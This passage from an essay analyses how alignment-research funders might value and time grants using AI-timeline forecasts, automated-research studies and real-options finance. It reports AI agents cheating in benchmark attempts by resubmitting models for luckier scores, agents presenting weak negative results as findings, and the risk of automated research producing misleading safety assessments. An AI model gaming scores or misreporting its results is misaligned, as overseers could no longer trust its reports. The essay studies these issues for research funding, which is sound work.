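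Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

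The date also depends on how the trend is extended. Lifland and colleagues get February 2027 when they require their full model to match METR's estimate of the current speedup, but mid-2028 when they extrapolate how much employees say AI helps them. A one-year seed grant made now would finish between those two dates.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks, which favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. The length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published anything comparable, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

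Some people in AI safety expect even less time than the AI Futures Project. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the first papers on human preferences and debate, spoke of a "reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls a government overthrow by May an outlier prediction and reports that even the AI safety community mostly expects the extreme risks in a few years.

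Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails whenever events take longer. A funder should therefore hold some grants that produce usable results within months and others that take years. The funder should also re-estimate the deadline at each go/no-go review, since forecasts can change a lot while a seed grant runs.

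### What a slowdown would do

A slowdown in AI development would delay the option's expiry date. If it reduced the deadline risk from 10% to 5%, the value of the standing example would rise from −$0.04m to $0.05m. If it moved a known date from two and a half years away to three and a half, the plan's value would rise from −$0.2m to $0.14m. A pause of a month or two would not help that plan, because it misses the original date by six months.

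The funder doesn't have to know yet whether a slowdown will happen. Suppose the known date is two and a half years away, there is a chance p that a slowdown will add a year, and the funder will find out before deciding on the follow-on grant. The plan is then worth −0.2 + 0.34p. It breaks even when p is 59%, the same as the break-even chance of finding follow-on money, because in both cases a good result is useful only if something outside the project also goes well.

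A slowdown is far from certain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

More time also makes it more attractive to wait for information. In the McDonald and Siegel rule, cutting the deadline risk from 10% to 5% raises the required ratio of value to cost from 1.46 to about 1.6. But if companies stop training new models, a funder that was waiting to study those models has to wait longer. A slowdown is therefore most useful for theory, training people and experiments on existing models.

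### Leaving the research to AI systems

If AI systems will soon do alignment research faster and more cheaply than people, a funder might do better to keep its money until then. This is partly why ARIA canceled its £18m phase. In the running example with no deadline risk, the seed grant stops being worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-six chance that AI systems would produce the same result in time anyway.

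The best evidence for waiting comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, and tested them against three to five benchmarks for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

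The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven problems these ideas covered, the agents' best method overtook the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, excluding the computing needed to train the models.

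The comparison favored the agents because they, unlike the people, could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

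In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder kind of task. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model credits to answer the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

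The agents mostly made errors of judgment. They tested good hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their credits unspent. When automated reviewers criticized the work, they added caveats instead of changing the design. A run with a different model had nearly all the same problems. The weaknesses were not subtle, though two papers are a small sample and the reviewers knew that AI had written them.

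Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, so the difference probably lies in the tasks. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a score to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues left them to decide what counted as a good answer. A funder has good reason to leave a research direction to AI systems if a reliable benchmark already exists, but better reason to pay people now, including people who can build the benchmark, if nobody knows how to measure success. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labor, in which people choose the measurements and refine the methods that agents find.

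Better agents may overcome the problems that Kirgis and colleagues found, but funders would still need to know when to trust the agents' work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that a new system is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. In most fields, later experience exposes the remaining errors, but here people might not discover one until after they have released a dangerous system.

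Combining the evidence is also difficult. Agents built from the same model share their training and data, so their errors are likely to overlap more than those of separate human teams. Suppose ten AI-run checks each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million times. If they share a blind spot because the same model designed them all, they could all miss it 20% of the time.

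Bowkis and colleagues therefore want researchers to find out beforehand whether agents trained on checkable tasks will do well on tasks nobody can check reliably. If they won't, people need a better way to supervise those tasks, and debate in its current form doesn't solve the problem of overlapping errors. Researchers also need some assurance that the first generation of agents isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. A funder can't safely leave these questions to the agents, because it would need the answers to judge their work. This is a good reason to fund such research now, though it doesn't show that any particular proposal will succeed.

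Short timelines are less damaging if the same AI progress also helps a human team finish before the deadline. If AI halved both the cost and the length of the follow-on grant, the standing example would break even at a deadline risk of about 34% instead of 8%. But the largest gains that Anthropic's staff reported to METR came from unreleased models, which outside grantees can't use.

### Earlier models of when to spend

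The philosopher Toby Ord discussed the timing question before the current forecasts, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Early work suffers from what he calls nearsightedness, which means that people can't see a distant problem clearly and may work on the wrong part of it. He thought specific research done then might be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. Training people, attracting more of them and choosing a better direction are better done early, because their benefits have time to grow. Research that has to happen in a long sequence of steps is also better started early.

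Ord recommended building up the field first and leaving most technical research for later decades, relying on a survey that implied most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, the time for that research has already come, and the same reasoning favors direct research over programs that would take ten years to produce results.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared preparing for human-level AI that arrives within 20 years with preparing for human-level AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. He argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work therefore helps more on a problem that will receive less work in total. If AI arrives early, others will have less time to contribute, so preparing for that case can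 be worthwhile even if it is unlikely.

His first model multiplies three ratios: how likely early AI is compared with later AI, how well today's work suits each case, and how much more work the later problem will eventually receive. The median guesses from a few colleagues at Oxford were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work in future, work on the later problem was about 1.5 times as valuable. The guesses varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest answers and 153 with the highest.

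The recent forecasts would change the first ratio. If AI by 2035 is now as likely as AI later, and the other guesses still hold, the ratio in favor of the early problem is 15 to 1 in the first model and 3 to 1 in the second. The other guesses have probably changed too, since far more people now work on the early problem than in 2015.

Cook and Corlouer, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), modeled a single funder that divides its money each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. The funder maximizes

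U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the chance that AGI arrives at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well given the research and influence built up by then. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, mainly covers other catastrophes. Returns diminish quickly, so doubling the spending on research speeds it up by only 23%. Q follows an S-shaped curve, on which money does the most good near the steep middle.

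With the preferred inputs, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year. Actual spending at the time was estimated at 3% at most. If AGI was likely around 2030, the best rate was about 25% if making it safe was easy and 35% if it was hard. If AGI was likely around 2050, the best rate was about 15% if safety was easy and between 5% and 9% if it was hard (the article gives different figures in different places). If safety is hard, the funder should therefore spend faster when time is short, but save more when there is time to build up enough money to make a difference.

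The model has about 40 adjustable inputs and assumes that spending can't delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer think its greatest weakness is that it handles research funded by others poorly. Their estimate of the available wealth included $17bn belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. Saving money for later is also risky, and a 2% discount rate may understate that risk.

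They also considered a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming. Six months' warning, during which a tenth of the money could be spent, made the outcome 36% better by the model's measure. It also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm. But they assumed that doubling research spending during the alarm would speed up research by less than 4%. In the standing example, the $2m follow-on grant takes two years, so six months' warning would help only if most of the work were already done.

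## Valuing research that has no market price

Every valuation of the running example so far has multiplied a guessed payoff by a guessed probability. Traders price options on shares without guessing the probability of a payoff, and much of the real options literature borrows their formulas. These formulas work because traders can buy and sell the share itself, which nobody can do with a research direction.

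### Pricing an option by copying it

Suppose an asset trades at $100 and will be worth either $150 or $70 in a year. The interest rate is zero. A call option to buy the asset for $100 at the end of the year pays $50 if the asset rises and nothing if it falls.

An investor can get the same payoffs without the option by buying 0.625 of the asset for $62.50 and borrowing $43.75 of that sum. If the asset rises, the holding is worth $93.75, which leaves $50 after the investor repays the loan. If it falls, the holding is worth $43.75, exactly enough to repay the loan. This portfolio costs $18.75, so the option must cost $18.75 too. If the option cost $20, a trader could sell it, buy the portfolio and keep $1.25 without risk.

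The 0.625 is the gap between the option's two payoffs ($50) divided by the gap between the asset's two values ($80). The loan equals the value of the holding after a fall. Neither calculation uses the chance of a rise, so an investor who puts it at 50% and one who puts it at 90% should agree that the option is worth $18.75. The chance of a rise affects the option's value only through the asset's current price of $100, because investors would bid up an asset with better prospects.

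A shortcut gives the same price. If the chance of a rise were 37.5%, the asset's average value would equal its price, since 0.375 × 150 + 0.625 × 70 = 100. With that chance, the option pays 0.375 × 50, or $18.75, on average. Smith (1999) explains in *Much Ado About Options* that these "risk-neutral" probabilities are not forecasts, because they combine the market's beliefs with the compensation investors want for bearing risk. The Black-Scholes formula, which is standard for share options, applies the same reasoning to a price that moves continuously. It requires the share's volatility, meaning how much its price varies, but not the chance that the price will rise.

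### What breaks without a traded asset

Now suppose the $100 is only the owner's estimate of what a research project is worth. Nobody can buy 0.625 of the project, so if someone offers the option at $30, no trader can profit by correcting the price. The trading argument shows only that the option is worth between zero and $50. The owner needs a probability of success to get a single figure. With an even chance of success, the project is worth $110 on average and the option $25.

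Lint (2002), in *Retrospective Insights from Real Options in R&D*, points out that copying a project's value requires a traded asset that moves exactly in step with the project in every possible future, which is unlikely in research. He describes Merck as the first company to build option pricing into its research decisions, and says it used the volatility of shares in similar biotechnology firms as a stand-in. *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals*, a guide from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, describes Black-Scholes as invalid in many such cases because drug projects are so hard to copy. For alignment research, the nearest traded assets are shares in AI companies, but these could easily rise while a safety method fails.

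A funder could still put the standing example into the Black-Scholes formula. The asset would be the direction's average worth of $1.2m, the exercise price would be the $2m follow-on grant, and the option would expire in a year. With no interest, the formula gives these values:

| Assumed volatility per year | Right to make the follow-on grant | After paying for the seed grant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.06m | −$0.14m |
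| 100% | $0.28m | $0.08m |
| 200% | $0.72m | $0.52m |

Analysts can roughly estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but a research direction has none. WIPO warns firms against assuming high volatility just because they don't understand a project.

The funder could calculate the volatility from its own estimates. With the stronger signal (70% hits and 20% false alarms), the seed grant changes the direction's value from $1.2m to either $3.36m or $0.48m, which is a volatility of about 84%. The formula gives a value of $0.21m for the follow-on right, compared with $0.34m from backward induction, because it assumes many small movements instead of one jump. This answer is less accurate, and calculating the volatility already requires every estimate that backward induction needs.

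### Pretending that the project is traded

In *Real Options*, Copeland and Antikarov (2005) begin with the project's NPV, calculated as if managers can't change course. They treat this as the price the project would fetch if it were traded. They then estimate how much the value could vary, build a tree of possible values, and price the flexible project as an option on the inflexible one.

Companies already estimate market values for assets that aren't traded. An analyst who discounts an unlisted factory's income at the rate investors require for similar risks is estimating what the factory would sell for. *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* argues that a manager who accepts this method has already accepted enough to price options on the factory. That is a good answer to someone who trusts discounting but not options, but it doesn't help a funder who has no confidence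 in the original estimate of a research project's value.

Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, objects that the resulting valuations can contradict market prices. He imagines a company drilling for an unknown number of IBM share certificates. The company would be foolish to value each certificate from its own model of IBM's business when it could look up the share price. Alignment funders have no price to look up, so the pretend price of $1.2m is just the funder's 10% multiplied by its $12m.

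### Options on options

Research often has several stages, so paying for one stage buys the right to pay for the next, which finance theorists call a compound option. Suppose the asset from the first example rises by half or falls by 30% in each of two years, and the call at $100 expires at the end of the second year. After one year, the holder must pay $10 to keep the call. If the asset has risen to $150, the call is worth $50, so paying gains $40. If it has fallen to $70, the call is worth less than $2 and the holder gives it up. The risk-neutral chance of a rise is 37.5%, so the compound option is worth 0.375 × $40, or $15.

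Robert Geske published a formula for the continuous version in 1979. It handles the stages but assumes a traded asset whose price moves smoothly. The Roberts and Weitzman rule also handles stages, but it needs only the funder's own estimates.

Lint's history of a steel project shows how the assumption that prices move smoothly can mislead even when some market prices are available. In the early 1990s, the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens considered a pilot plant for a new coal-based process for making iron. The plant had a negative NPV, but Lint valued it with Black-Scholes, estimating volatility from past coal and oil prices, and found it worthwhile because those prices were so volatile.

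Several of the assumptions turned out to be wrong. Hoogovens kept its old plants in good condition, so it never faced a fixed date for switching. The technology developed into a different process, and an American partner appeared who could share the risk. Managers worried less about energy prices than about whether the process would work at full scale. Lint thinks a compound option might have been more realistic, but also recommends combining option models with simpler scoring methods.

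### Simulation

Vinay Datar and Scott Mathews developed a valuation method that needs neither a traded asset nor a volatility estimate. An analyst simulates many possible outcomes, subtracts the cost of the later investment from each, replaces every loss with zero because the investment is optional, and takes the average. The analyst can discount benefits and costs at different rates.

In the standing example, 10% of simulated outcomes gain $10m and the rest count as zero. The average is $1m, or $0.8m after subtracting the seed grant, which matches the value with a perfect signal. An analyst who replaces every loss with zero assumes that the funder will know the final outcome before paying for the follow-on grant. If the signal is imperfect, the analyst should instead simulate what the funder will believe after the seed grant. With the stronger signal, this gives $0.34m, the same as backward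 induction and about a third of the $1m average.

### Trees with stated probabilities

The simplest response is to draw a decision tree and state the probabilities explicitly, as the running example does. For risks with no relevant market, Smith advises taking the expected value and discounting it at the risk-free interest rate.

In *Real Options in Defense R&D*, Celiktas (2016) recommends decision trees over option pricing for military research. He works through three DARPA programs, one each for the options to wait, stop and expand, and finds that each option raises the program's value. These are simple teaching cases, but military research, like alignment research, has no reliable measure of its final output.

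Smith and Nau (1995) show in *Valuing Risky Projects* that decision trees and option pricing must give consistent results if analysts apply both correctly. In the first example in this section, the $100 asset has an even chance of rising and returns 10% on average. An analyst might average the option's payoffs to get $25, discount by the same 10% and arrive at $22.73. But anyone can copy the option for $18.75. The analyst has used the asset's discount rate for an option that is much riskier than the asset, and has left the alternative of copying the option out of the tree.

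Smith and Nau also show how to combine the methods when an investor can hedge, or cancel out by trading, only some of the risks. In Smith and McCardle's *Valuing Oil Properties* (1998), companies can hedge oil prices by trading futures, but nobody trades the production rate of a particular reservoir. The analyst therefore uses market prices for the oil price risk and expert judgment for the production risk.

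Almost all the risk in an alignment grant is of the second kind, so the combined method reduces to an ordinary decision tree. An exception arises when a foundation plans to fund follow-on grants by selling AI shares. It can sell $2m of shares now and hold the cash, so it doesn't need to forecast the share price.

### One gas field, five answers

Borison compares five methods using one example. A company can buy and develop a gas field for $175m, pay $20m for the right to do so in two years, or do neither. The table gives his results after subtracting those costs.

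| Method | Develop now | Buy the option | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the field with a gas company's shares | −$18m | −$1m | Neither |
| Black-Scholes with the company's own estimates | $50m | $51m | Option |
| Treat the field as if traded | $147m | $93m | Develop |
| Decision tree, treating all risk as private to the company | $299m | $280m | Develop |
| Market prices for gas, judgment for the amount of gas | $50m | $105m | Option |

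This disagreement is weaker evidence against real options than it looks, because the methods cause only part of it. Borison also changes the inputs. For example, the copying method assumes 100 billion cubic feet of gas, while the last three methods assume 145 billion on average. The decision tree gives a much higher value than the "as if traded" method mainly because it discounts at the safe rate instead of 13%. Borison prefers the last method in the table and regards a plain decision tree as a reasonable approximation when nearly all the risk is private.

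### How many companies use these methods

The best-known surveys of real options use date from the 2000s. When John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2001) surveyed 392 chief financial officers, about 27% said they always or almost always used real options, compared with about 75% for NPV. Marcus Hartmann and Ali Hassan (2006) found that drug companies made limited use of the method and that complexity was one obstacle. Stanley Block (2007) found that 14% of 279 large US companies used real options. These surveys used different questions and covered different companies, so the lower figure in 2007 doesn't show that use was falling.

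Brandão et al. (2005), in *Using Binomial Decision Trees to Solve Real-Option Valuation Problems*, cite an earlier study that found only a "modest evolution" towards these methods within some companies. According to the finance magazine CFO, interest was greatest in oil, mining, drugs and biotechnology, where companies have plenty of data to support their assumptions. In a more recent guide, WIPO says many organizations list the options in a project at the start without formally valuing them. WIPO prefers trees to Black-Scholes, partly because managers find them easier to understand and defend. An alignment funder has much less data than an oil company, which is another reason to use lists and trees instead of formulas like Black-Scholes.

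### How much the answer depends on the inputs

In *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation*, Alexander and Chen (2018) changed the standard assumptions and found that an option's value can fall as the project's value becomes more volatile, and can rise with the cost of investing. The option's value also depends on how often the owner can make decisions and how large the project is compared with the owner's wealth. If nobody can hedge the risks, two investors can correctly put different values on the same option. Alexander and Chen therefore think such values are useful for ranking one investor's opportunities, but aren't prices.

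A grant's size relative to the funder's resources matters here too. Suppose a funder considers halving its resources as bad as doubling them would be good, and counts a grant's benefits as money returned. If such a funder has $1bn, it should value the running example with the stronger signal at close to the full $0.14m. If it has $22m, it should value the plan at about zero, because there is an 18% chance of spending $2.2m on an unworkable direction.

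Researchers seldom test their models thoroughly. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers and found that 66% changed one input at a time, while 22% changed two together. Only four papers used global methods, which vary all the inputs at once and measure how much each contributes to the result. Testing is probably even less thorough across the whole field, since the review covered only papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis in their title, abstract or keywords.

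Changing one input at a time can give the wrong advice. In the standing example with the stronger signal, doubling the chance of a workable direction to 20% raises the value of the staged plan to $0.88m, compared with $0.4m for paying the $2m at once. Doubling the value of a success to $24m instead raises the staged plan to $0.98m, while paying at once is again worth $0.4m. Either change alone strengthens the case for a seed grant, but if both happen, the funder should skip it. Paying at once is then worth $2.8m, and the $0.2m seed grant couldn't change the decision, because the follow-on grant would still be worth making, though only barely, after a bad result.

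Kozlova and Yeomans recommend varying all the inputs together and list free software for this, such as the Python library SALib. Their advice is sound, but these global methods still require someone to choose a range for each input.

### What alignment research adds

Drug companies can't match a project's payoffs with a portfolio of traded shares either, but they can estimate its sales. An alignment method may never earn any revenue, and people who agree about the science can disagree about how to measure its benefit. One funder might count reductions in the chance of a catastrophe, while another counts methods that developers adopt or years of research saved.

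The dollar value a funder puts on these units can change its decision. Suppose a successful direction would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.012 percentage points. A funder that would pay $1bn for a reduction of one percentage point should value the success at $12m, as in the standing example. At $500m a point, the success is worth $6m and the seed grant isn't worth making. At $5bn a point, it is worth $60m, and the funder should pay for the whole direction at once.

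The funder can postpone this argument by calculating the cost per success. With the stronger signal, the staged plan costs $0.7m on average and has a 7% chance of completing a workable direction, which works out to $10m per success. With the weaker signal (60% hits and 30% false alarms), the cost per success is about $14m. The funder can compare these figures across proposals without putting a dollar value on a catastrophe, if the successes would be about equally useful. It still needs a dollar value to decide how many proposals to fund.

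The probabilities also come from a small number of people, who have few past cases to learn from. Even 20 completed directions would provide little evidence about the true success rate. All 20 would fail 12% of the time if the rate were 10%, and 36% of the time if it were 5%, so a funder that saw no successes could hardly tell which rate was right.

A share option ends on a known date with a published price, but some research successes may never be visible. If developers use an alignment method and no disaster follows, the method may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger. Adoption is easier to observe, so a funder can at least record whether its forecasts of adoption were right, and estimate the value of adoption separately.

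### Substitutes for a price

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities in a structured way. The funder should ask each person separately, before any discussion, and ask for counts, such as how many of 100 similar proposals would be workable, and how many of ten workable ones would look bad after a year. The answer to the second question gives the hit rate, which people tend to leave out when they argue about whether an idea is promising.

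Suppose three equally credible experts put the chance of a workable direction at 2%, 10% and 18%. The average is 10%, so the plan with the stronger signal is still worth $0.14m. If the funder could find out which expert was right, it would decline at 2%, gain $0.14m at 10% and gain $0.73m at 18%. Those outcomes average $0.29m, so the information is worth about $0.15m. Paying the experts for a few days to explain their disagreement would cost much less than that, though it might not settle who is right. Better questions also won't help if none of the experts know the answer. When Wen and colleagues asked human experts which of two AI research ideas had performed better, the experts did no better than guessing.

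A funder can also infer from its past decisions how much it values a success. If it paid $2m for a research direction with a 10% chance of success, it acted as if a success were worth at least $20m. Valuing a success at $12m in a similar proposal would then be inconsistent. This check can reveal that program officers are using different standards, but not which standard is right, because the earlier grant may have been a mistake.

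Impact certificates are an attempt to create a market for research that has none. A certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for what a project achieves. Investors buy certificates early, hoping that a philanthropic funder will pay more for them if the project succeeds. This rewards investors for spotting good projects, and an active market might combine the knowledge of many people.

A certificate's price would still be hard to interpret. If investors expect a later funder to pay $12m for a success, a price of $0.6m could mean that they see a 5% chance of success and are sure the funder will pay, or that they see a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance of payment. For alignment research, the later funder would face the same disputes about units and the same invisible successes, so investors would partly be guessing its opinions. Because a certificate can't be worth less than nothing,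 investors would also ignore the harm a risky project might do, unless the later funder refused to buy certificates for projects that had been reckless at the start. Certificates seem better suited to work with a result that outsiders can check within a year or two, such as a tool that finds hidden flaws in a model.

### A method for funders

A funder can make a defensible decision with a decision tree of two or three choices and a range for each input. The tree should include the choices to fund nothing and to fund everything at once, because a seed grant can compare well with only one of them. For each input, the funder writes down a low, middle and high figure and the reason for each. The funder then finds the best plan for every combination of figures, which can be done in a spreadsheet in an afternoon.

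With grants of $0.2m and $2m, the best plans for the standing example are:

| Chance of being workable | Success worth $6m | Success worth $12m | Success worth $24m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fund nothing | Fund nothing | Seed grant, if the signal is the stronger one |
| 10% | Fund nothing | Seed grant, if the signal is the stronger one | Seed grant |
| 20% | Seed grant, if the signal is the stronger one | Seed grant | Pay for the whole direction |

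Two program officers who disagree about the $12m can use this table to see whether their disagreement changes the funding choice. If both think the chance is 20%, but one estimates $9m and the other $13m, both will still choose the seed grant with either signal.

The funder should then add break-even values for the inputs that the table leaves out. In the middle cell with the stronger signal, the chance of finding follow-on money has to be at least 59%, the deadline risk at most 8% a year, and the chance of continuing after a bad result at most 12%. Each limit assumes everything else goes well, so the funder also has to test these inputs in combination. Suppose follow-on money is 80% likely, the deadline risk is 4% and the chance of continuing after a bad result is 5%. Any one of these problems alone leaves the plan worth between $0.06m and $0.08m, but all three together produce a loss of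 about $0.03m.

In the middle cell, the decision depends on whether the signal is the stronger or the weaker one, so the funder would do better to redesign the seed grant's experiment than to get another opinion on the $12m estimate.
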